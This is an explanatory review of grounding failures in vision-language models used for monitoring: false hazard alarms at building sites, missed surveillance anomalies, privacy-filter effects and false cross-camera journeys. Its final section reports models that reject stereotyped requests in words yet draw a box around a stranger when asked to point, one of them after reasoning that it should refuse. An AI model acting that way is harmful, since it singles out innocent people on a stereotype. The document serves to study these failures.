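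Face-matching software itself can also misidentify a customer. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* recounts an example from a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in 2023 against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. According to the complaint, a false match led staff to stop a girl of 11 and search her. Whether the software or an employee made the error matters to a retailer because a better matching algorithm might prevent a case like hers but would not stop a manager from approaching the wrong customer.

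Even a correct match can lead to a false accusation if the watchlist entry is wrong. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 three weeks earlier, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a pseudonymous blog. On that earlier visit he had bought a packet of cat treats for £7, and the shop's own CCTV showed that he had paid. Facewatch again called it human error. Better face matching would not have prevented the accusation, but checking the footage of the earlier visit first could have.

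## What has gone wrong in factories and on building sites?

Many hazards on building sites depend on where people stand, since an excavator can kill a worker under its boom but not one far away. In 2024, 1,034 construction workers died in the United States, and transport and contact incidents, which include being struck by vehicles and machines, accounted for 39% of those deaths. A monitoring system therefore has to recognise both the worker and the machine and judge where they are in relation to each other. Zhou, who cites these figures, tested two VLMs on this task and found that they raised the alarm for most workers who were well clear of the machine.

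### The same worker, near and far

Zhou started with ConstructionSite-10k, a collection of 10,013 site photographs with labels for violations of four safety rules. In each of 355 scenes, software cut out one worker, erased everyone from the picture and filled the gaps. It then pasted the worker back in to make two pictures, one with the worker near the excavator and one with the worker far from it. The pictures differ only in the worker's position, so any difference in a model's answers must come from that.

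Manufacturers could test product inspection models for shortcuts in the same way, by photographing a part before and after scratching it. A model that had learned to recognise one production line's trays instead of scratches would give the same answer both times.

Zhou measured the distance between worker and excavator in the image, not on the ground. This was the number of pixels between the centres of their bounding boxes, divided by the square root of the area of the excavator's box. If that box is 400 pixels wide and 225 high, the square root of its area is 300 pixels, so a worker 600 pixels away is at a distance of 2. The median distance was 0.79 for near workers and 2.23 for far ones.

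The two models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, both small and open. For each picture, they had to answer HAZARD or SAFE to whether the visible worker was close enough to the excavator's operating zone to be at risk. Qwen labelled 300 of the 355 near scenes hazardous, but also 263 of the far ones (74%). It got both pictures right in only 47 of the 355 pairs. InternVL answered HAZARD for all 710 pictures.

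The worker's position did have some effect on both models. Zhou calculated a hazard score for each picture from the probabilities of the two answers. The near scene had the higher score in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL, compared with about 50% expected from a model that ignored position.

### Three explanations for the false alarms

Zhou's three explanations correspond to the three steps at which grounding can fail, and each leads to a different prediction:

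1. If the model does not see the worker or the excavator, it should mostly miss hazards, because a scene without a worker gives no reason for an alarm.
2. If it sees both but does not register how far apart they are, moving the worker should have no consistent effect on the score.
3. If it registers the distance but answers mainly on the basis that both are there, the score should rise when the worker is near, but it should already be high when the worker is far away.

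A simple formula expresses the third explanation: S = b + Δr. S is the hazard score in log-odds, so the model answers HAZARD if S is above zero. The term r is 0 for a far scene and 1 for a near one. That makes b the average score of a far scene and Δ the amount that nearness adds. (The full formula also has an error term for differences between scenes.)

Qwen gave the average far scene a score (b) of 0.68, and nearness added 0.62 (Δ), which raised the probability of HAZARD from 66% to 79%. Nearness moved the score in the right direction, but the average far scene already scored above zero, so Qwen wrongly favored HAZARD there too. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, so the odds of HAZARD in an average far scene were already about 3,000 to 1.

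Zhou also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish near scenes from far ones using only a model's internal activations. On pairs not used in training, the probe reached an AUC-ROC of 82% for Qwen and 91% for InternVL, while the models' own hazard scores reached only 68% and 63%. So the activations contained more information about the worker's position than the models' answers reflected, which fits research in other fields on models that encode visual evidence but answer wrongly.

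The evidence against the first explanation is less clear. When Zhou asked Qwen directly whether a worker was visible, it answered yes for only 55% of the far scenes, probably because many of the pasted workers were small. Zhou argues that a missed worker cannot explain a false alarm, which is reasonable. But the figures imply that in at least 69 far scenes, Qwen did not confirm that a worker was visible and still answered HAZARD when asked about the worker's safety.

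### How much the worker's presence matters

To find out where the high scores came from, Zhou tested the same 355 scenes without any workers, so the correct answer was always SAFE.

| Scene | Qwen: answered HAZARD | Qwen: mean score | InternVL: answered HAZARD | InternVL: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11% | −0.8 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Worker far away | 76% | 0.7 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Worker near | 85% | 1.3 | 100% | 9.1 |

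(Qwen's 76% for far scenes counts the answers it wrote out, while the 74% above comes from the hazard score.)

Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving that worker close to the machine raised it by another 0.62. The worker's presence therefore affected the score 2.4 times as much as nearness did. InternVL's score rose by 3.26 and 1.03 respectively, a ratio of 3.2.

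Zhou calls this a co-occurrence bias, a term that fits Qwen better than InternVL. InternVL classified every scene with an excavator as hazardous, even without a worker, so an excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce that answer. It also answered HAZARD for 52% of unedited photographs that showed a worker but no excavator.

The scenes without a worker contain no pasted object, so the pasting itself could account for part of the increase. A control with a barrel or traffic cone pasted in the same spot would have shown whether the score rises for any new object or only for a person.

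The distance measure is imperfect because someone who appears beside an excavator in a picture may be standing well behind it. Some of the "far" labels are also debatable, since the closest quarter of the far workers starts at 0.8 excavator sizes, about the same distance as the median near worker. But the label is hard to dispute for the farthest quarter, who stood between 3.5 and 20.6 excavator sizes away, and Qwen still answered HAZARD to 66% of those scenes. It did so for 78% of the scenes in the closest quarter, so distance made little difference.

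The editing may matter more, because about three quarters of the final pairs show a worker who has been resized, which could look unnatural. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed Zhou's visual check. Most of the others failed because the worker was too small to identify. Software pasted those workers in again at a larger size, and 271 more pairs passed. That makes 351 pairs, not the 355 reported, and the paper does not explain the difference.

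### Do the false alarms occur in unedited photographs?

Zhou tested Qwen on all 70 photographs in ConstructionSite-10k that show a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, and on 70 that show a worker and an excavator but no violation. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. Its hazard score had an AUC-ROC of 56%, barely better than guessing.

A balanced test makes Qwen's precision look better than it would be in use. The collection has 654 photographs that show a worker and an excavator but no violation. If Qwen made errors on all of them at the same rate as in the test, it would raise about 579 false alarms alongside its 65 correct ones, a precision of about 10%.

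Many benchmarks would hide this problem. Suppose 80 of 100 safe test photographs lack a worker, an excavator or both. A model that raises an alarm whenever it sees both would raise none for those 80. Its specificity (the share of safe scenes that trigger no alarm) would be 80%, even though it never judges distance. Zhou recommends reporting specificity separately for safe scenes that contain both a worker and an excavator.

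A smaller set of unedited photographs, 50 of each kind, complicates the conclusion about presence and nearness. Qwen answered HAZARD to 34% of the photographs with only an excavator, 48% of those that also had a distant worker, and 98% of those with a worker close by. Zhou presents this as the same pattern as in the edited pictures, but here a distant worker added 14 percentage points and nearness added another 50. Zhou chose the photographs with the most distant workers, which favours nearness in this comparison, and the photographs also differ in other ways. Still, Qwen seems to take more account of distance in real photographs than the ratio of 2.4 suggests, at least when the distances are extreme.

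The probe's AUC-ROC fell to 52% on unedited photographs, which is close to guessing. Zhou attributes this to crowds, odd viewpoints and partly hidden workers, which the edited pictures did not have. The probe may also have learned to detect people near the edge of the picture rather than people near the machine. The software usually pasted the far worker as far from the machine as the picture allowed, which is often near the edge. The best evidence that Qwen registers the distance but overrides it therefore comes from edited pictures. In ordinary photographs, Qwen may often fail to register the distance at all.

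According to Zhou's review, general-purpose VLMs also raised too many alarms on ConstructionSite-10k. They flagged more violations than experts did, with high recall but low precision. Sahraoui (2025), in *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested two small open models on the same dataset and reports competitive results, but only with certain prompts. Sahraoui also cites estimates that up to 57% of hazards on building sites go unnoticed, so people are an imperfect standard too.

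### Attempts to repair the models

Zhou tried to find the parts of Qwen that cause the false alarms and switch them off. The first test switched off eight attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input, that were associated with false alarms. The model then cleared 15 percentage points more of the scenes where the worker was far away, but missed 10 points more of those where the worker was near. Raising the score needed for an alarm would have had the same effect. A stricter search found heads with no strong link to the worker's position, but switching those off made false alarms slightly more common. None of 101 tests on individual neurons changed the share of far scenes cleared by more than about five points.

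Zhou also tried steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while it computes an answer. Steering Qwen away from the pattern associated with false alarms had almost no effect. A selective version worked better. The probe estimated from Qwen's activations how likely the worker was to be near the excavator. If that probability was below 25%, the software shifted the activations in a direction that lowers the hazard score.

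With this correction, Qwen cleared 58% of far scenes, up from 22% without it. The uncorrected model had cleared 26% in the main test, but the repair experiments used smaller pictures to save memory. The correction also lowered the share of near scenes Qwen caught from 86% to 78%. Any method can reduce false alarms by missing more hazards, so for a fair comparison Zhou raised the uncorrected model's alarm threshold until it also caught 78% of near scenes. At that threshold, it cleared 36% of far scenes.

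In a set of 355 near and 355 far scenes, each method would therefore miss about 80 hazards. The higher threshold would leave about 229 false alarms, and the correction about 151. The correction is better than the higher threshold, but the uncorrected model would miss only about 51 hazards, so a site manager who used the correction would have to accept about 29 more missed hazards.

The correction is also far from ready for use. It changed none of InternVL's answers, because the shift was too small to overcome such high scores. Even for Qwen, the probe alone did better than the corrected model, with a balanced accuracy of 75% compared with 68%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of near scenes caught and the share of far scenes cleared. The correction relies on this probe, which was close to guessing on unedited photographs, so it would probably not help on a real site without a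 better probe.

### Hazards without visible evidence

VLMs also report hazards when the picture contains no evidence of them. In *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, to list the hazards in 260 site photographs. For 55.0% of the hazards it reported, annotators found none of the visible signs that such a hazard requires. For four other models, the figure ranged from 44.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 62.3% (LLaVA-1.6).

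Orooje and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, software retrieves the five most similar pictures from a set of 1,040 labelled site photographs and gives the model a description of their hazards. The second is a checklist that allows the model to report a hazard only if it detects at least one sign each of unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and an organisational failure. For a fall, these could be a worker near an open edge, a missing guardrail and the absence of a safety barrier.

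| What GPT-4V used | Unsupported share of reported hazards | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General question only | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Instructions to cite visible evidence | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| General question, then a check of each claim | 18.5% | 70.6% |
| Checklist | 8.1% | 86.1% |
| Similar photographs | 4.3% | 89.8% |
| Checklist and similar photographs | 1.0% | 89.9% |
| Both, plus regulations and a written report | 6.1% | 89.6% |

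The last step made the results slightly worse because the model sometimes added hazards to the report while writing it, after the checklist had finished. The complete system also reduced unsupported claims in the other four models, to between 4.8% and 11.2%.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that the models now base their answers on the photograph. The similar photographs come with hazard labels that the model can copy. Orooje and colleagues made sure that no site appeared in both the test set and the labelled set, but both sets came from the same three collections, so copied labels may often have been right for the test photographs too. The researchers attribute a third of the remaining false alarms to these labels. When none of the five retrieved photographs showed the right kind of hazard, 26.3% of claims were unsupported, compared with 3.8% when at least one did. Giving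 the model the labels without the test photograph would show how much it relies on them, but none of the study's nine set-ups did this.

The test may also contain few scenes like Zhou's. Annotators had a separate category for false alarms where a sign of the hazard was visible but the arrangement was safe, for example because the worker was far from the excavator. But almost all of GPT-4V's false alarms under the general question were in the "no visible sign" category. Either GPT-4V was good at judging safe arrangements or it was shown few of them, and Zhou's results make the second more likely.

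The system also does not always follow its own checklist, which requires all three kinds of sign to be visible before it reports a risk. In one published example, it reports a risk of falling from a scaffold while noting that no worker is behaving unsafely.

Poor images mainly led to missed hazards. Recall was 93.5% on clear photographs and 77.2% on the 32 blurred ones. The researchers recommend retaking such images or sending them to a person, because an empty hazard list for a blurred photograph could give false reassurance.

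### The wording of the request

A detector that accepts text can fail because of how someone names an object. In *Vision–Language Models in Construction*, Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues (2026) tested Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. They used 144 photographs of 48 kinds of object and asked for each object in several ways. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 1.

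| Wording | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday name | construction barrier | 0.561 |
| Synonym | barricade | 0.555 |
| Technical term | impact barrier | 0.483 |
| Plural of the technical term | impact barriers | 0.454 |
| Definition from a technical standard | a 20-word description | 0.314 |

A safety engineer who copies precise terms from a standard could therefore get worse results than one who uses everyday words. But part of the drop may come from changes in meaning. For one object, the everyday name was "split system" and the technical term was "ducted air-conditioner". Split systems often have no ducts, so the detector may have been right not to match the two.

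Even with everyday names, precision was only 45%, so more than half of the boxes were wrong. The test was also lenient, accepting any box with an IoU above 0.25 instead of the usual 0.5. In one example, the researchers asked for a generator, a fire extinguisher and a duct in a picture without a duct, and the detector labeled something else "duct". But adding an absent object to the request hardly changed average precision, so the example doesn't show how common this error is.

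Asking for several objects at once raised the F1 score from 0.547 to 0.577 indoors but lowered it from 0.575 to 0.520 outdoors. These differences could be due to chance because there were so few photographs, but they are still a reason to test a detector with the exact list of objects a site will use.

### Whose helmet is it?

To check protective equipment, a system has to match each item to the right person. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* describes a pipeline that processes video after a shift. A detector finds workers and equipment, and SAM 3 outlines them. The software then assigns a helmet to the worker whose bounding box contains the centre of the helmet's outline.

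This rule prevents some mistakes in groups, but it does not check that the helmet is on the worker's head. A helmet in a worker's hand normally lies inside the worker's box too, so the rule would count it as theirs. If two workers overlap in the picture, the centre of one helmet can lie in both boxes. The software also flags a violation if it has not detected a helmet, vest or pair of gloves after a certain time. It can therefore flag workers who are wearing the equipment, for example when their gloved hands are out of view.

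A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, is meant to catch such errors in three passes. In the first, it acts as a safety inspector and describes the video without access to the detector's results. In the second, it acts as a senior officer, with access to the results but not the first description. In the third, it compares the two accounts and labels each item present, absent or unclear. It must also name the frame that best shows each hazard, so that a supervisor can check it.

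The first two passes run separately so that one can't copy the other, but the same model does both. If it tends to report danger whenever a worker and a machine are together, it may make the same mistake twice and treat the agreement as confirmation. The reported 12% gain in precision over a single pass comes from an informal review by the system's three developers of 12 videos they had also used to develop it. This is too little evidence to tell whether the passes help on another site.

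### Robots that work near people

Factories have a similar problem with distance when people and robots share a space. Robots already have safeguards such as speed limits and protective stops, but a VLM could serve as an additional monitor. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses simulated scenes with a person and Spot, a robot about a metre long. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on human judgement. The scenes are furnished rooms, not factory floors, so the results are only indirect evidence about factories.

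Each test clip shows three moments. In one task, the model classifies the robot as moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen. Each task has 450 clips, split evenly between the three answers, so guessing would get a third of them right. Some of the safe clips are near misses, in which the person is within 1.5 metres of the robot but no collision follows. The table shows results with pictures from the robot, the person's head and two external cameras.

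| | Current state correct | Warning correct | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 51% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 51% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| Human expert | 75% | 76% | 22% |

The human figures come from one expert, who saw only a third of the clips in this condition. Still, the expert was right far more often and raised fewer false alarms.

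GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much larger than the models in Zhou's study, also raised alarms when a person was merely close. The models also seem to have missed other dangers because a person was present. Averaged over all models and set-ups, they recognised 39% of the robot's collisions with people but only 21% of its collisions with its surroundings. When they misclassified an imminent collision with the surroundings, about half the time they warned of a collision with the person instead. Collisions with the surroundings were hard to recognise partly because the robot's own cameras don't show its whole body, and the expert struggled with them too.

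An overhead map of the scene reduced false alarms on near misses to 34% for GPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for Gemini Robotics-ER. But with the map, Gemini Robotics-ER hardly ever correctly warned of a collision with the surroundings, scoring 8.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Comparing false alarm rates alone would hide this weakness and make it look like by far the best monitor.

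Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot moving among people, asking it whether anyone was within a metre of the robot. Motion-capture equipment had measured the true distances. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of clips, about what guessing would give. When it had to predict the next moments, it raised a false alarm in 10 of 12 near misses.

The model also had to estimate the distance and say whether it was shrinking. Its verdict matched its estimates in 49 of 50 clips for each task, but the estimates correlated only weakly with the measurements (0.24 for the current state and 0.44 for warnings). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model misperceives distance. But GPT-5.5 wrote its estimates and its verdict in the same response, so it may have produced estimates that fitted the verdict. Zhou concludes instead that the models register distance but give it too little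 weight. If Wang and colleagues are right, giving distance more weight would not help GPT-5.5, because the distances it perceives are wrong.

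## What has gone wrong in streets and other public places?

Nobody can list in advance every event that cameras in streets, stations and schools are meant to catch. A street camera may record a fight, a fall, a fire or a lorry driving the wrong way. One approach is to ask a VLM an open question, such as whether anyone is behaving unusually or unsafely. The main risk then seems to be that the model answers "no" when something is happening.

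### Missed events

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, could detect anomalous behaviour in surveillance video. (Yao also led the study of pose-based shoplifting detectors.) They cut the video into clips of one, two or three seconds and asked the model to answer 1 for anomalous behaviour and 0 for normal. A clip counted as anomalous if any of its frames did. The researchers tried 13 wordings of the question, each with and without a list of the anomalies in the dataset, such as fighting or theft.

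Their main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R): F1 = 2PR/(P + R). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by raising an alarm only when it is certain. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%, F1 is about 0.04. The table shows the best result for each dataset. ShanghaiTech is footage from a university campus, and CHAD is a newer, higher-resolution dataset.

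| Dataset | Anomalies named in the prompt? | Best F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | No | 0.29 | 82% | 18% |
| ShanghaiTech | Yes | 0.64 | 81% | 53% |
| CHAD | No | 0.27 | 93% | 16% |
| CHAD | Yes | 0.48 | 90% | 34% |

The best result on ShanghaiTech corresponds to catching 168 of 315 anomalous clips, with 39 false alarms. This is probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the best wording and clip length after seeing the test results. With another wording and the same list of anomalies, the model caught only 9% of the three-second clips.

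Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can see the events but lacks the confidence to report them unless someone names them. That may be right, but part of the gain may come from telling the model what the dataset's makers count as an anomaly, not from better perception. ShanghaiTech counts cycling on a campus walkway as an anomaly, but a model asked to look for "unusual" or "unsafe" behaviour could reasonably classify a cyclist as normal. Naming the anomalies also does little to help with events that nobody foresaw, which were the reason for asking an open question.

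The model raised too few alarms here, where the basic prompt named no danger, but the models tested on building sites raised too many when Zhou's question named one particular danger. So it isn't safe to assume that VLMs generally raise too many alarms or too few. An operator has to measure both kinds of error with the exact question the system will use.

These scores measure whether the model detected an event, not whether it located the event in the image. The model returned a single digit, so it could get credit for detecting a fight when it was reacting to a cyclist in the background. The study also tested only one model, despite its general title. The "GPT" and "Gemini" labels in its results refer to the models that wrote the prompts. Larger models may well do better.

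### Fog, rain and small objects

Street cameras also have to work in bad weather and at night. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents AD²-Bench, a test for such conditions with about 10,000 images and 70,000 questions. The images cover rain, snow, fog, sandstorms, night, dawn and overcast skies, often with crowded or partly hidden objects. The questions have four levels: finding objects, reading their details, judging how they relate to each other, and deciding what to do.

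For boxes, the score is the IoU, with no pass mark. For single points, it is 1/(1 + 0.005d), where d is the distance in pixels from the correct point. This is lenient for small objects. A point that is 20 pixels off scores 0.91, even if the pedestrian is only 12 pixels wide and the point lands on someone else.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. The researchers trained their own model, EGVOR, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to output bounding boxes and descriptions of the evidence before it answers.

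| Model | Overall | Points | Boxes | Relations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGVOR | 67.7 | 85.9 | 69.7 | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 38.0 | 7.3 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.7 | 76.8 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 68.1 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.1 | 48.8 | 10.3 | 54.4 | 59.6 |

Low scores such as Gemini's 7.3% for boxes reflect the coordinate format at least partly, and perhaps mostly. The paper's appendix explains that many models write coordinates as proportions of the image, which often fail to convert into the right boxes. Leaving out the two coordinate tasks and averaging the rest in the same way gives both EGVOR and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 66%, so EGVOR's lead over Gemini comes almost entirely from the tasks in which the format matters.

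AD²-Bench is also a poor guide to how much bad weather harms performance, because it has no matching pictures of the same scenes in good weather. Wei and colleagues do compare the models' uncertainty in clear and adverse conditions, using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy rose from 0.59 to 1.03 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.76 to 1.04 for EGVOR. The two models were almost equally uncertain in bad weather. EGVOR's smaller rise, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness, occurred only because EGVOR was less certain in good weather.

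The paper also includes pictures of the models' attention. In everyday scenes with simulated fog, Qwen's attention scatters over the background while EGVOR's stays on the relevant object. On a real rainy street where the models had to count vehicles, Qwen attends to pedestrians and EGVOR to the vehicles. Wei and colleagues write that these pictures "confirm" that their method stabilises attention, but a few selected examples can't confirm that, and the researchers did not measure how much attention fell on the evidence across the benchmark. Even if they had, attention to the evidence doesn't establish that a model's answer depends on it.

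A training experiment offers better support for the method. When the researchers added a reward for accurate boxes, accuracy on TreeBench, a separate benchmark, rose from 40.2% to 49.9%, and the average overlap with the correct boxes rose from 27.7% to 43.8%. With a cruder reward, which only encouraged the model to cover the relevant objects, overlap reached 77.9% but accuracy fell to 1.1%, so training can produce high location scores without producing correct answers.

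The individual failures are easier to interpret than the averages. In one night-time picture, a turning car partly hid several pedestrians on the far pavement, and most models missed them. In a rainy picture, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 both missed a dark car crossing the road ahead. When the researchers drew a point on the car, both models detected it, which suggests the information was in the image but the models had not found it. This is only one picture, but it fits Mundra and colleagues' finding that marking the target improves answers.

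Most of the images come from driving datasets, with a camera at windscreen height. From a street camera on a pole, people look smaller and different things block the view. Wei and colleagues also report results on the monitoring questions of another benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, which are closer to this use. All 12 models they list got fewer than half of its perception questions right. EGVOR scored highest, at 48.4%, and GPT-4o scored 34.1%. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

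### Privacy filters

Operators can blur faces or replace people with synthetic figures to protect the public's privacy. Telling whether two people are fighting depends mainly on their posture and movements, so hiding faces should make little difference to a well-grounded model.

In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on videos from RWF-2000, a collection of real fights and normal scenes. Each model described a video in words, and a separate text classifier then decided whether the description better fitted "fighting" or "normal". They used three filters: blurred heads, synthetic faces and synthetic bodies.

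Accuracy fell in every case, by 1.8 to 5.0 percentage points with blurred heads, 1.0 to 4.5 with synthetic faces, and 4.0 to 11.3 with synthetic bodies. The smallest differences could be due to chance, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. Synthetic bodies reduced accuracy the most for three of the four models, which Benschop and colleagues attribute to inconsistencies in the altered video. Because a fight consists of movement, a figure that changes from frame to frame can easily obscure it.

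Some models tended to miss fights and others to raise false alarms, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show. The table therefore separates the two kinds of error. The share of fights caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates, which is possible because accuracy here is the average of the results for fights and for normal scenes.

| Model | Fights caught: original | Fights caught: synthetic bodies | False alarms: original | False alarms: synthetic bodies |
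|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 93% | 92% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| NVILA-8B | 79% | 64% | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 87% | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| VideoLLaMA-3-7B | 75% | 51% | 8.5% | 2.0% |

Judged only by false alarms, VideoLLaMA-3 seems to benefit from the filter, but it missed almost half of the fights. Qwen still caught nearly all the fights it had caught before, but it also flagged more than a third of the normal scenes.

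Blurring people's heads raised Gemma's false alarm rate from 20.5% to 31.0%, even though their arms and bodies stayed visible. The models may associate blurred faces with crime reports, where they are common, but the study did not test this. Blurring an irrelevant area of the same size, such as a patch of wall, would show whether any blur has this effect or only blurred heads do. Either way, an operator who plans to use a privacy filter should test the system with the filter on.

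### Alarms at the Olympics and at a school

Official evaluations of such systems in public use are rare. Around the 2024 Olympics, France allowed police and transport operators to try automated video analysis for eight kinds of event, without face recognition. An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux reported to the government in January 2025 that performance varied widely with the kind of event, the location and the camera position. The software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas or moved in the wrong direction. Its results for crowd density were mixed. It did poorly on abandoned objects, partly because it confused them with street furniture, and it was of little use for detecting fires and falls.

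The difference between these events makes sense in terms of grounding. To detect an intrusion, software only has to find a person and check whether they are inside an area someone has marked in the picture. A bag is abandoned only if its owner has left, and even a perfectly placed box around the bag may not show this. The software has to connect the bag to a person and follow both over time.

A more serious false alarm occurred on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A 16-year-old student was sitting outside with a bag of crisps when Omnilert, a gun detection system, reported a gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon. He told the local broadcaster WBAL-TV that he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out. The software therefore seems to have located the right area, the student's hands, but misidentified what was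 in them.

People had reviewed the alert twice before the police arrived. According to Omnilert's statement to BBC News, its reviewers checked the image and sent it to the school district's safety team, which found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. The second review therefore caught the error that the first had missed, but did not stop the police response. Omnilert maintained that the process had worked as intended.

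Systems that describe home camera footage make similar mistakes, with less at stake. In 2025, an Ars Technica reviewer reported that Google's Gemini for Home had described his dog as a deer in the family room.

### One journey from two cameras

A system can also produce a false claim even when each camera's output is correct. A commentary in Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. At 8:14, a camera records someone entering the pharmacy. At 8:20, another records a nurse crossing the lobby. No camera covers the corridor between the pharmacy and the lobby. If the tracking software labels both as the same person, it joins the clips into one route, and a security officer may believe that the nurse has just left the pharmacy.

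Both clips are genuine, and the boxes around both people may be perfect. The second clip has an evidence region for the claim "a nurse crossed the lobby", but neither clip has one for "the nurse came from the pharmacy", which depends on a comparison between the two people and on six minutes that nobody recorded. Checking each box against its own image would not reveal this gap.

Even a low error rate can produce many false journeys when the software compares many people. Suppose 50 other people cross the lobby in the minutes after someone enters the pharmacy, and the software has a 1% chance of mistaking each of them for that person. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Staff in identical uniforms would be harder to tell apart, so the error rate could easily exceed 1%.

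Single-camera tests can't catch this kind of error. MOTChallenge, a well-known tracking benchmark, gives people a new number when they leave the picture and come back, so it doesn't test whether software recognises them after a gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise excluded tracking across successive cameras from the original scope of its Face in Video Evaluation. A system could do very well on both and still regularly report journeys that nobody made.

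The commentary recommends a trial with volunteers whose real movements are known, under ordinary conditions such as crowds, similar uniforms and camera failures. The trial should count false joins and broken tracks separately, because a false join can place an innocent person in a room they never entered and a broken track can hide a real intruder. Software that never links two sightings would make no false joins but would be useless for following anyone. The system should also be able to leave a doubtful link open and show the last sighting, the next one and the gap between them.

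Corrections also need testing. In the proposed trial, a reviewer rejects a false link and then checks whether the correction reaches every alert, report and database that copied the link. In the Baltimore County case, which involved one camera alert rather than a journey, the safety team had made a correction, but the principal acted without it.

The commentary documents no real case of a false journey, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they occur. The street figures it cites are for face matching. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 live face-matching alerts in its annual report of September 2025 and classified ten as false. Officers approached six people after those false alerts and arrested none of them. Similar figures for tracking would have to include what happened to people after a false join, because the number of joins alone does not measure the harm.

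### Pointing at people without evidence

Some requests have no correct region. Nothing in an ordinary street photograph can show which of several strangers uses drugs, so a model that draws a box around one of them relies on a stereotype. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse such requests. They wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair shared an image and an intent, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box.

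In one example, a model was given a picture of a divided neighbourhood and asked which group of people uses drugs. Its written answer was that the image contained no evidence of this. When it had to give a location instead, it returned a box. The table shows how often the five models refused, on average.

| Kind of request | Pairs | Refused in words | Refused to point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes | 14,578 | 75.9% | 16.7% |
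| Direct harm, such as finding a place to take drugs unseen | 659 | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Physical danger, such as choosing an object that will injure someone | 164 | 43.8% | 12.7% |

All five models were less likely to refuse when they had to point, in all three categories. On stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to point in 40.9% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 15.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5.3%. VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning first, refused in 0.6%. It gave reasons to refuse in 64.5% of cases but drew a box anyway in nearly all of them.

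To test whether models answered because the pointing format left no room to refuse, the researchers told four of them that they could return a tiny placeholder box in the corner of the image instead. On stereotypes, this raised refusals from 40.9% to 67.8% for Claude and from 5.3% to 23.6% for Gemini, but lowered them from 15.0% to 11.8% for Qwen. The format therefore explains part of the problem for some models, but not all of it.

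The scoring has weaknesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. An empty answer or a box around something clearly irrelevant also counted as a refusal, so a model that is bad at pointing could look safer than it is. Deliberate refusals would then be even rarer than the reported figures. The images are not surveillance footage, so the percentages may differ for a search through street video.

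Still, the failure matters for any monitoring system that lets operators search by description. An operator who types "the person who looks like a thief" could get a box around a stranger, without the objection that the same model would have included in a text answer. The box would look like evidence for a claim that the image cannot support. If the camera automatically zooms in on the box or follows the person inside it, the system acts on the model's guess before anyone has questioned it.

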